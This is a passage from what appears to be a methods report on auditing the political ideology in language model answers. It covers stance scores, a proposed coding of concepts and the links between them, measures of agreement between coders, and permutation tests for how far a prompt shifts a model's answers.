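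Aldahoul and colleagues also measured inconsistency by coding each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as -1 and calculating the variance. The models averaged 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the median voter. But with only these two values, the variance equals 1 - m², where m is the average answer, so it adds no information beyond the average. A variance of 0.60 means about 82% of the answers fall on one side, but it doesn't show whether the exceptions are concentrated on one issue. The scores for separate issues are better evidence of hidden extremes.

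Kour and colleagues avoid this problem by using answers with several degrees of strength and reporting two more numbers for each topic. One is the average strength of the answers, ignoring their direction. The other is 1 minus the standard deviation, which falls when answers to questions on the same topic conflict. On free speech and competition, the models tended to take strong positions in both directions.

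Scores also depend on the comparison. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models when Aldahoul and colleagues asked it to vote as a member of Congress but among the most conservative when it answered as a voter, and GLM 5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern.

An auditor should compare conditions topic by topic before averaging. If a prompt moved answers on housing to the right and answers on policing equally far to the left, the overall score would not change.

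### What a stance score leaves out

The two rent-cap answers get the same stance score because the score doesn't record their reasons. This omission matters more when answers with the same stance call for different policies. In another invented example, two answers strongly support paying every adult a basic income. In the first, the reason is that people are free only if they can refuse a bad job, so the payment should come on top of public healthcare and housing. In the second, the reason is that people are free only if the state stops making choices for them, so the payment should replace those services. Both answers get the highest support score, although their reasons lead to incompatible programs.

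Collecting more answers makes the average score more precise, and a better judge makes fewer mistakes about which side an answer takes. Neither can reveal the difference in reasoning between the two answers, because both take the same side.

Debevc and colleagues found a real case of this when they told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians. Excluding the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers pointed left as instructed, but only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, rejected the statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test scores this as a libertarian answer, the same as a rejection based on individual rights. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem and did not measure how often it occurs.

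Broad labels lose even more information. When users asked about alternate histories involving the Nazis, the judges in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues classified 59% of Grok's answers as conservative, a label that would also apply to an answer that favored lower taxes.

### What left-right scales do well

Left-right scales remain popular in political science because they summarize much of political behavior. When Aldahoul and colleagues placed 1,327 members of Congress according to their votes, the main dimension almost completely separated Democrats from Republicans. Among voters, one dimension accounted for 32% of the variation in answers to 46 questions on subjects as different as abortion and government spending, which is a large share for a single dimension. Configurational coding has no comparable record of describing how people vote.

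Researchers can also use the scales to compare models with each other and with people. On the voter scale, strong Democrats averaged about -3 and strong Republicans about 4. Aldahoul and colleagues used this scale to compare three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All three moved left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on the 2022 survey questions. Auditors can therefore use a stance score to detect a substantial political change in a model without interpreting its reasoning.

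Scoring a model's answers is a weaker guide to how the model will affect its users. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, the same researchers picked models with strongly liberal or conservative scores on an issue and had participants discuss a proposal with them for three minutes. When the models behaved naturally, they had no detectable effect on participants' views. Telling a model to argue for a side made its effect 10.6 percentage points larger.

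Combining stances on many topics can also recover some of the structure that a single stance loses. The two answers on basic income agree about the payment, but they should disagree about closing public clinics. In the study by Kour and colleagues, models' positions on related topics tended to be correlated, at about 0.91 for adoption and surrogacy, and models that supported socialism tended to oppose individualism. But positions on immigration, secularism and caution about AI were also closely correlated, and the researchers could only guess at the reason. The study covered only ten models, several from the same developers, so these correlations are weak evidence of how ideas are connected.

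Stance scoring works best when the auditor can predict where two ways of reasoning will lead to different policies. For the rent-cap pair, the auditor could ask whether the cap should cover new arrivals and whether courts should be able to overturn it. If the tested prompt changes those answers, a stance score will detect the shift with little effort. It will miss a shift that affects only the reasons, or one that affects only policies the auditor didn't think to include. Finding those requires reading the arguments, which is harder to automate. Debevc and colleagues report that their judging models agreed about the broad stance of an answer but not about whether its reasoning was consistent.

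## Coding the concepts in an answer and the links between them

Configurational coding replaces a general judgment about an answer's reasoning with narrower questions about the answer's concepts and the links between them. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* points out that using classifiers to label texts as ideologically biased or unbiased arguably assumes that neutral texts exist. Configurational coding doesn't need that assumption, because it only compares one set of answers with another.

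The procedure below is a proposal that researchers have tried only in parts, on tweets, news articles and political speeches.

### Ideology as a network

Joseph and colleagues built the closest existing system and tried it on tweets about race. They treat an ideology as a network of concepts on four levels.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | An abstract ideal that guides conduct | Collective liberation |
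| Attitude | A tendency to judge something favorably or unfavorably | Support for affirmative action |
| Belief | A judgment that a statement is true | Police disproportionately target people of color |
| Rationalization | A reason that justifies a belief | Credit scores take no account of race, so they reproduce racial gaps |

Links run within a level or between neighboring levels, so a value can connect to an attitude but not directly to a rationalization. Both rent-cap answers express the same attitude, support for the cap. Answer A combines it with the value of running one's own life and the belief that unpredictable rents make this impossible. Answer B combines it with loyalty to established families and the belief that newcomers are displacing them.

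Joseph and colleagues keep stance out of the network because people state positions in particular conversations, where what they say may depend on the audience or on strategy as well as on their attitudes. They also separate framing from ideology. Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to emphasize, while an ideology is the system of meaning behind that choice. This distinction lets researchers ask which ideologies a frame conveys, though Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars separate the two less sharply.

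An auditor can't tell from one answer whether a prompt changed a language model's framing or something more general. If the prompt mentions housing and appeals to belonging appear only in answers about housing, a change of framing is the simpler explanation. That explanation becomes less plausible if belonging also determines the model's answers about schools and courts.

An ideology should also be coherent in four ways:

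- **Subject matter:** it concerns a particular domain, which the researcher should name.
- **Time:** some concepts and links persist while others change.
- **Society:** a group shares it, but not everyone does, and each member expresses only part of it.
- **Concepts:** its concepts have stronger links with each other than with outside concepts, and it doesn't both support and oppose the same thing.

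An auditor can look for most of these in a model's answers, and can test persistence over time by repeating runs and checking later turns of a conversation. Social coherence has no obvious equivalent in the answers of a single model.

For their demonstration, Joseph and colleagues used 62,045 tweets that 607 widely retweeted users posted between 2012 and 2022. They wrote a codebook of 112 concepts from the racial ideologies of color-blindness, intersectionality and white supremacy. An open-weight model, GPT OSS 20B, then listed the concepts in each tweet, with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each. It also recorded whose view the tweet expressed and whether the tweet's author accepted it. The tweet's author held the concept in 80.4% of the 73,112 codes, and the researchers set the rest aside. An audit also needs to record whose view an answer expresses and whether the model accepts it, because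 models often describe views without endorsing them.

The researchers estimated links from how often two concepts appeared in the same user's tweets within a year:

> expected count = N × r₁ × r₂ × e^Ω

N is the number of pairs of tweets, weighted by how close together they were posted. r₁ and r₂ are the user's rates of expressing the two concepts, and Ω is the strength of the link between them. The concepts appear together as often as chance predicts when Ω = 0, and twice as often when Ω = 0.69. Part of Ω is the same for everyone, and the rest depends on the user's ideology.

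The version with the best overall results contained only color-blindness and intersectionality, with three known adherents of each as fixed reference points. It scored 0.878 at matching concepts to ideologies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most characteristic concepts of intersectionality were values, while those of color-blindness were an attitude and two beliefs. Rationalizations had almost no links, partly because few tweets contain them. An audit that asks for recommendations with reasons should find more rationalizations.

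The method is seriously limited for an audit because its formula treats two concepts that appear together the same way whether one justifies the other or the writer is weighing them against each other. Links in the model can only raise the expected count, so they can't represent a conflict. A coder has to read the argument to learn how an answer connects two concepts.

The researchers also didn't check the codes by hand, and they warn that coding errors could have produced any of their results. For example, a prominent advocate of intersectionality tweeted "Race is not real. Anti-Black racism is real", and GPT OSS 20B coded this as the color-blind belief that race is superficial. The statistical model estimated almost no chance that this person would express that belief. Joseph and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to choose tweets for human review. An auditor can do the same but shouldn't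 correct the codes automatically, because a prompt that makes a model argue out of character would produce the same kind of mismatch even when the codes are correct.

### Writing the codebook

The auditor first decides which subjects count as political. In the minimal design, these are the questions' eight topics. Coders can skip sentences that only give background, such as the city's vacancy rate, unless the answer uses them as reasons.

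The list of concepts should come from both theory and the answers. Theory suggests concepts such as liberty, equality and authority, but a list based on one theorist can leave out concepts that others consider central. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025) describes a way to find more concepts. A language model summarizes a sample of texts and proposes categories, which experts then merge, refine or discard. For European Parliament debates on AI, the proposed categories included "AI Risks" and "AI Impact on Work".

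The sample used to build the list of concepts should include answers from every condition, since the tested prompt may introduce concepts that the baseline lacks. The auditor should then leave the sampled answers out of the final comparison. Otherwise the list would be fitted to the same differences it is used to test.

Coders also need rules for telling apart the rival meanings of each concept. *Demokratiebegriffe als „Superkonzepte“* (Gsänger, 2019) applies Freeden's theory to democracy and distinguishes three levels: the components of a concept, the concept itself and the configuration it belongs to. Two texts can use the same concept but draw on different components, so a coder can tell which meaning a text uses by looking for particular components.

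Some words cover too many concepts for a single codebook entry. Freeden calls democracy a "superconcept" because it consists of several concepts, much as an ideology does. Gsänger cites two scholars who define democracy as self-government by free and equal people. They rejected the literal definition, "rule of the people", because it would also cover East Germany and the People's Republic of China. A codebook could therefore have separate entries for popular rule, political equality and individual freedom.

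A possible entry for security looks like this:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Present | The answer treats protection from a loss or threat as desirable |
| Meaning 1: planning | Predictable conditions let people make plans |
| Meaning 2: keeping one's place | An established group keeps its position against outsiders |
| Meaning 3: physical safety | People are safe from violence or crime |
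| Another meaning | The answer makes clear what it wants to protect, but no listed meaning fits; the coder writes it down |
| Unclear | The answer doesn't make clear what it wants to protect |

The last two codes need explicit conditions because vague leftover categories cause errors. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) examined a codebook that sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. It told coders to use "Other" for events that didn't fit elsewhere, and Llama 3.3 70B recognized only 42% of these events. Tai and Li wrote explicit conditions for "Other" and required evidence of deliberate targeting before a killing counted as an assassination. On new texts, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

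Rules can also contradict each other. In a second codebook, on how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits, one rule classified statements about what Europe "should" do as merely descriptive, while another allowed them to count as claiming or sharing credit.

When a model's code differs from a human label, Tai and Li read five to ten similar cases to find out why. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the label may be wrong, the rule may be unclear, or the researchers may still have to decide what the concept covers. They reword a rule only if it is unclear. One revision raised Gemma 4 31B's F1 score on the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, so an auditor should test the codebook with the model that will do the coding.

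For each concept in an answer, the coder records:

- a quotation that shows the concept is present
- whether the answer endorses the concept, rejects it or only reports someone else's view
- its meaning
- its weight, which is 1 for a passing mention, 2 for a part in the argument and 3 if the recommendation would lose a main reason without it
- its links to other concepts.

One concept supports another when the answer uses the first to justify the second. It limits another when the answer accepts both but lets the first restrict the second. Two concepts conflict when the answer treats them as incompatible and gives one up. The codebook must specify the direction of each link. If an answer values security because it makes people free, liberty justifies security, so the coder records "liberty supports security". Without this rule, another coder could reasonably record the reverse.

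### The rent-cap pair as a record

The table applies these rules to the two invented answers, with weights in parentheses.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Planning (3) | Keeping one's place (3) |
| Liberty | Running one's own life (3) | Absent |
| Fairness | A fair return for owners (2) | Absent |
| Belonging | Absent | Family history and long residence (3) |
| Authority | Absent | Acting at once (2) |
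| Judicial control | Absent | Rejected (2) |
| Links | Liberty supports security; fairness limits security | Belonging supports security; security supports authority; judicial control conflicts with authority |

Coders could disagree even about this simple pair. Answer A never uses the word "liberty", so the coder must infer it from the phrase about people running their own lives. A second coder might give liberty a 2, reasoning that security alone justifies the cap. In Answer B, the claim that the city "belongs to" certain families could be about membership or ownership. If coders often disagree about such phrases, the codebook needs an example of each.

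### Finding core concepts across many answers

A weight of 3 means that a concept is important to one answer, not that it is core in Freeden's sense. Security is naturally important in an answer about rent or crime, so the auditor has to check whether it also determines answers on subjects where other concepts would be enough.

A core concept should be both widespread across topics and frequent within them. The minimal design gives 50 answers on each of eight topics per condition, or 400 in all. Suppose belonging has a weight of 3 in 96 of these answers. If 48 of them are about housing and 48 about immigration, belonging dominates those two topics but plays no major part in the other six. If there are 12 on each topic, belonging recurs across all eight but has a lower weight in about three-quarters of the answers.

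Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. An auditor could require a weight of 3 in at least half the answers on six of the eight topics, fix this rule before coding, and report whether a stricter or looser one changes the result. The choice of topics also affects the result, because questions mostly about welfare would make equality look core in almost any model.

Links also help identify core concepts, since a core concept should justify others more often than others justify it. A concept's frequency does not always match its position in the network. Joseph and colleagues found that intersectionality's most characteristic concepts were values, but only 5% of the possible links between its values were present, compared with 32% for color-blindness.

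### Measuring agreement between coders

Before comparing conditions, the auditor needs to know whether two coders produce similar records. The share of codes on which they agree can mislead, because coders who almost always record "absent" will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

> α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same codes were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

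In this invented example, two coders check ten answers for liberty and belonging.

| | Both say present | Both say absent | Coders split | Simple agreement | Dₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Belonging | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The coders disagreed on two of ten answers for each concept, so Dₒ is 0.2. Dₑ is the chance that two codes drawn at random from all 20 differ. For liberty, ten codes are "present" and ten are "absent", which gives 2 × (10/20) × (10/19) = 0.53. For belonging, only two are "present", which gives 2 × (2/20) × (18/19) = 0.19. Although the coders agreed 80% of the time, they never found belonging in the same answer, and alpha reflects this.

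Krippendorff recommended relying on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. A version of alpha for ordered codes suits the weight field because it treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3.

An auditor should calculate alpha separately for each concept and field. Most concepts will be absent from most answers, so a combined figure could hide poor agreement on the few that matter. Alpha is also unstable for rare concepts. With only 100 answers, changing one code can change it substantially.

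### People and language models as coders

At five minutes per answer, one person needs about 167 hours to code 2,000 answers. A language model is much faster, and recent evidence suggests it can match people who work from the same written rules.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 language models each judged whether the concept was present in each text, without discussing difficult cases. The table shows how well the researchers agreed with each other on eight of the concepts.

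| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Alpha among the researchers reached 0.80 for only one of the 14 concepts, negative campaigning, and 0.667 for only three. On the seven concepts with the highest agreement, the researchers' average alpha was 0.61. Alpha between each model and the researchers ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 on these concepts, except for Mistral 7B, one of the oldest models. On the other seven, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the range for the same models was 0.29 to 0.44.

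The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. On the higher-agreement concepts, a model's code matched one researcher's about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, but 66% when they didn't. Clearer rules helped both people and models. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for an adversary's domestic politics, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level, though two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

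These human scores are a low standard because the researchers had no training or practice round. In an example from Tai and Li, the team that developed the codebook on credit for European summits reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The codebook may leave out some of what the original coders learned, in which case a model given only the codebook couldn't apply it.

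The tasks Nakamura and colleagues studied were also simpler than configurational coding, since each required only a yes-or-no answer about one concept. *Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?* (Cristiano and Giovannetti, 2026) tested something closer to the interpretation an audit needs. Three people trained in discourse analysis answered eight questions about each of 30 opinion articles on Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick answered the same questions five times each, and the researchers compared each model's most common answer with the human consensus. Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, measures agreement beyond chance.

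| Question | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) | GPT-4o matches consensus | Llama 4 matches consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative description of the attack | 0.69 | 90% | 90% |
| Purpose of the headline | 0.61 | 97% | 70% |
| Main agent | 0.41 | 83% | 70% |
| Target of the action | 0.36 | 83% | 40% |
| Group the text dehumanizes | 0.29 | 73% | 60% |
| Share of the text about the attack | 0.28 | 80% | 60% |
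| Number of euphemisms | 0.15 | 67% | 50% |
| Number of negative terms | −0.02 | 73% | 73% |

Both models classified "mass slaughter" and "carnage" as euphemisms. They also tended to attribute dehumanizing language to an article that was only quoting someone, until the researchers told them to consider the writer's own opinion. GPT-4o is now old, so newer models may avoid these mistakes. But the people also disagreed about euphemisms, and a better model wouldn't fix that.

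A model's answers need checking even when repeated runs agree. GPT-4o's five runs on euphemisms agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.74), but a third of its final answers differed from the human consensus.

A practical approach is to have several models code every answer and have people review the cases where the models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people code a small random sample first. That sample can reveal mistakes that the models share, such as the one both made with "carnage", which a review of disagreements would miss. No coder, human or model, should be told which prompt produced an answer. The models' own political leanings could also affect their coding and need a separate test.

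### Word embeddings and lexical multidimensional analysis

Some methods find patterns in words without a codebook of meanings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. An auditor can compare the average embedding of "security" in each condition. If the average is farther from "plan" and "predictable" and closer to "families" and "newcomers" in one condition than in another, the model is using the word differently.

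Such a distance needs a reference point. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how Wikipedia's language editions present the same concepts and reports each distance relative to a floor. Liberalism fell below the floor, at −0.038, and freedom was close to it, at 0.010, while censorship was well above it, at 0.108. A reader can tell from these distances which concepts the editions present differently, but not what the differences are.

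Embeddings can reveal changes that nobody thought to include in a codebook, and they take little compute. They work less well when an answer expresses an idea without its usual word, as Answer A does with liberty. They also don't show whether one concept supports or limits another.

Lexical multidimensional analysis looks for groups of word pairs that tend to appear in the same texts. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, applied it to 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19. Some promoted disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted medical standards. The analysis had five steps:

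1. Reduce words to their basic forms and remove those with little content, such as "the".
2. Find the words that are unusually common in each set of articles compared with the other.
3. Find words that often occur within four words of these keywords, and keep the 500 strongest pairs from each set.
4. Use factor analysis, a statistical method that groups variables that vary together, to find pairs that tend to occur in the same articles.
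5. Have an expert read the articles that score highest and lowest on each resulting dimension and give the dimension a name.

One dimension ran from "Disputed Treatments" to "Broad Focus", which covered the pandemic's effects on mental health. Salari and colleagues point out that the two ends of a dimension need not be opposing ideologies. In this case they are mostly different subjects.

The researchers then asked four models 36 questions, with and without articles typical of one end of a dimension. With a regular prompt, supplying the articles made the answers more similar to the reference texts in 41 of 48 comparisons. For disputed treatments, the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87. This shows that the models used the articles, but an answer based on an article will usually resemble that article, whatever the article's ideology. The researchers applied the analysis only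 to the articles, so the result doesn't show whether the answers' own word patterns formed an ideological dimension.

In one case where the effect on the content was obvious, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected hydroxychloroquine combined with azithromycin as a treatment for COVID-19 when given a regular prompt and no retrieved articles. When the prompt described an ideological dimension and told the model to reflect it, Gemini said the combination could be effective. A stance score would detect that reversal more easily.

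An auditor could instead pool the answers from all conditions, run the analysis on them, and check whether the tested prompt changes their scores on any dimension. Short answers contain few word pairs, so this approach would probably need more text than the minimal design produces. The analysis could still suggest new entries for the codebook.

### Where coders are likely to disagree

Coders will probably agree most often about whether a concept is present, at least when it has a recognizable subject, such as taxes. Coders agreed much less about moral and emotive rhetoric, and many contested concepts are more like that rhetoric than like taxes. Clearer definitions and more explicit rules about what to include should help, as they did for coding an adversary's domestic politics.

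There is less evidence about meaning. The low agreement on euphemisms and dehumanization suggests that coders will have trouble when a text only implies its meaning. They are also likely to disagree about weight. People's estimates of how much of an article concerned the October 7 attack had a kappa of only 0.28, though agreement rose to an alpha of 0.55 when near misses counted as partial agreement. Deciding whether removing a concept would take away a main reason for a recommendation seems harder than estimating how much of the text is about that concept.

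Links are the least certain field in the record, and there appear to be no published figures for how well coders agree on links between political concepts. The closest evidence comes from the October 7 articles, where agreement was moderate at best on who acts (0.41) and who is the target (0.36). Coders must also agree that both concepts are present before they can agree on a link. If they agree on each concept 90% of the time, independently, they will agree on both only 81% of the time, before they consider how the concepts are connected. A pilot should therefore measure agreement on links first, since they most clearly distinguish this method from counting concepts.

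## Calculating how far the arrangement has moved

After coders record the concepts in each answer, the auditor summarizes the records for each condition and measures how far apart the summaries are. In the invented example below, a model answers 20 policy questions once in the baseline condition and once under the tested prompt. A real audit needs several answers per question in each condition, but using one keeps the arithmetic short.

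| Invented example | Baseline | Tested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of liberty | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Weight of equality | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Weight of property | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weight of community | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Weight of authority | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Links between concepts | 6 | 7, including 3 from the baseline |
| Answers in which liberty means room to plan one's own life | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Mean stance, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
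| Answers flagged as harmful | 0 | 0 |

The stance score barely moves and the harm classifier flags nothing, but every other row changes considerably.

### Weights

To find a concept's weight in a condition, the auditor adds up the weights that coders gave it in all the answers and divides by the total for all concepts. In the baseline, for instance, liberty's weights might add up to 49 out of 140, or 0.35. Total variation distance compares the two lists of weights:

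> D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Here pᵢ is the weight of concept i in the baseline and qᵢ is its weight under the tested prompt. In the example, D = ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.40, so 40% of the total weight moved from liberty, equality and property to community and authority. The distance is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no concept in common. A concept that appears in only one list has a weight of zero in the other, so the distance also covers concepts that enter or leave.

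Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, applied the same measure to a model's whole answers. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times to name the best music album ever. At a temperature of 0.8, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* the rest. When the prompt presented the user as American, *Abbey Road* led with 64%, and the distribution of answers was 0.54 from the baseline. When the prompt presented the user as Spanish, the distance was only 0.10.

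Total variation distance has no direction, so a shift of 0.40 toward equality would look the same as this one. It also depends on the codebook. If the codebook treated liberty and community as one concept, their combined weight would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55, and the distance would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. As with stance scores, opposite changes on different topics can cancel out in the overall distance. The auditor should therefore publish the full list of weights and calculate the distance for each topic as well as overall.

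Another common measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, also runs from 0 to 1 but gives about 0.13 for the same two lists. To interpret either number, the auditor needs to know what the same measure gives when nothing relevant has changed.

### Links

Each condition also has a set of links. In this example, a link belongs to the set if coders found it in at least three of the 20 answers.

| Baseline only | Both conditions | Tested prompt only |
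|---|---|---|
| Liberty supports equality | Liberty supports property | Community supports authority |
| Liberty limits authority | Equality limits property | Community limits liberty |
| Equality limits authority | Community supports equality | Authority limits liberty |
| | | Authority supports property |

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared links by the number of different links in the two sets together:

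> J = shared links / all links = 3 / (6 + 7 − 3) = 0.30

An index of 1 means that the sets are identical, and 0 means that they share nothing. The result depends on what counts as the same link. If the auditor ignored the direction and kind of each link, "liberty limits authority" and "authority limits liberty" would match, hiding one of the most important changes in the example and raising the index to 4 / 9, or 0.44.

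The index also falls when one set is larger than the other. If a prompt led to longer answers that kept all six baseline links and added six more, the index would be 0.50, although no link had disappeared. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared links by the size of the smaller set, would be 1. *LoCo* (2026), a paper on image recognition, shows how far the two measures can differ. It compares graphs of compatible image labels that four language models generated. The average Jaccard index ranged from 36% to 70%, while the overlap coefficient ranged from 80% to 94%. In the invented example, the coefficient is 3 / 6, or 0.50, so half of the baseline links did disappear.

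### Meanings

For a change of meaning, the auditor calculates the share of answers that use a concept in a given sense:

> share = answers using that meaning / answers in which the concept appears

Liberty appears in all 20 answers in each condition. The share of answers that treat it as room to plan one's own life falls from 85% (17 of 20) to 20% (4 of 20). If a concept has several coded meanings, the auditor can put their shares into the formula for total variation distance.

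This measure can mislead when a concept becomes rare. If the prompt removed liberty from 15 answers and the other five kept the original meaning, the share would rise to 100%. The auditor should report the number of answers behind each share. Answers coded "unclear" need their own row, because vagueness about liberty does not necessarily indicate a shift to a rival meaning.

### The noise floor

Two baseline runs rarely produce exactly the same weights. To estimate the noise floor, the auditor can run the baseline ten times, five with the original questions and five with paraphrases, and calculate the distance between every pair of runs. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of these 45 distances, the value that only about one in 20 exceeds. In the invented example it is 0.12, so the observed distance of 0.40 is more than three times the floor.

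Each of these runs needs as many answers as each condition in the main comparison, because quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves chance differences. Links and meanings need their own noise floors. If repeated baselines shared only a third of their links, a Jaccard index of 0.30 in the main comparison would be unremarkable.

The paraphrases matter because models often react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. They also tested two Llama models on medical triage with several kinds of edit. In 14 of 24 cases, the edit changed the model's output more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. An auditor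 who measured noise only by repeating the same prompt would have reported all 14 as effects of the edits.

Yang and colleagues also found that larger edits changed more answers. On one triage task, the share of changed answers rose from 6% when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text to 14% when it altered 60%. A paraphrase should therefore change about as much text as the edit under test. A system prompt may add several hundred words, so paraphrasing a one-line question is a weak comparison. The neutral prompt in the minimal design is a better one, and its distance from the baseline should also be well below that of the tested prompt.

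A paraphrase can accidentally change a question's meaning, which would raise the floor and could hide a real effect. But effects can still pass the comparison. When Yang and colleagues asked the Llama models whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

Paraphrasing may affect structured measures as well. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had models rank 140 moral statements by priority. With paraphrased instructions, GPT-5.1's average ranking had a correlation with the original of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Part of the difference was ordinary variation, since its rankings under identical instructions correlated at only about 0.48. The check also used just three runs per wording.

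Coding also adds noise. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a language model to extract claims from another model's reasoning. Across three runs on the same text, the sets of claims had an average Jaccard index of 0.89 for one model's reasoning and 0.79 for another's. Human coders disagreed too in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), where the total variation distance between their labels was 0.45 with detailed categories and 0.19 with broad ones. The auditor should code each baseline run separately, using the same procedure as for the tested answers, so that the floor includes coding noise.

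### Swapping the labels

A permutation test estimates how often a distance as large as 0.40 would arise if the prompt had no effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one to compare a model's answers to a single question with and without a change to the prompt. Like Kröger and Barkett, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers between the two groups many times. If the change had no effect, the distance between the real groups should be similar to the distances between the shuffled groups.

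Their results show why a distance needs such a test. They asked GPT-4 a healthcare question and told it to act in a particular role. Four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, gave distances of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them statistically significant. Acting as a comedian gave a distance of 0.32, which was statistically significant.

An audit with many questions needs a different way of shuffling. If the auditor mixed all the answers together, one group might receive most of the questions about policing and the other most of those about schools. The solution is to swap labels only within each question:

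1. Calculate the distance between the real conditions, here 0.40.
2. For each question, toss a coin. If it lands heads, the baseline answer and the tested answer trade labels.
3. Recalculate the weights and the distance with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 9,999, and count how often the distance is at least 0.40.
5. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of repeats).

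If 11 of the 9,999 shuffles produced a distance of at least 0.40, p would be 12 / 10,000, or 0.0012. A distance this large would be very unlikely if the prompt had no effect on the answers.

The auditor can do the calculation by hand for the meaning of liberty. Suppose the meaning changed from planning one's life to something else on 13 questions, and changed in the opposite direction on none. A shuffle produces an equally large difference only if all 13 coins land the same way. That happens in 2 of 8,192 outcomes, so p is 0.0002.

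A small p-value from the permutation test is evidence that the prompt had an effect, but the prompt's length or tone could be the cause. Those explanations are less likely if the distance also exceeds the noise floor, which is measured with paraphrases and neutral prompts.

### Why ten answers to one question are not ten cases

Answers to the same question resemble each other. For example, answers to a question about police powers will almost always mention authority, whatever the prompt. If the tested prompt has a strong effect on that question alone, ten answers to it will all show the effect. An auditor who treated them as ten separate cases could mistake a narrow effect for a general one.

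A standard formula shows how much information is lost. With Q questions, k answers to each, and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is

> Qk / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With 20 questions, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of a similar problem on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller also recommends comparing scores question by question, because this removes differences between questions that affect both conditions equally.

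When there are several answers per question, the auditor should therefore toss one coin per question to decide whether to swap all of its answers. To estimate a margin of error, the auditor can draw whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculate the distance each time. The software library in *evalci* (2026) resamples groups of related answers this way. Formulas based on the normal distribution are a poor substitute in a small audit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points and shows that they can also fail when questions come in groups.

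Questions on the same topic may also be related. The minimal design has 40 questions but only eight topics. If the auditor swaps labels by topic, there are only 2⁸, or 256, arrangements. Swapping every topic gives the same distance as swapping none, so p can't fall below 2/256, or about 0.008. An auditor who wants to generalize to new topics therefore needs to include more of them.

Large effects usually survive such corrections. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues rechecked their results on political wording and user profiles with errors grouped by topic, question or profile. The effects of wording and the user's ideology held up, but several small effects of the user's race and age did not.

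### Many comparisons and rare links

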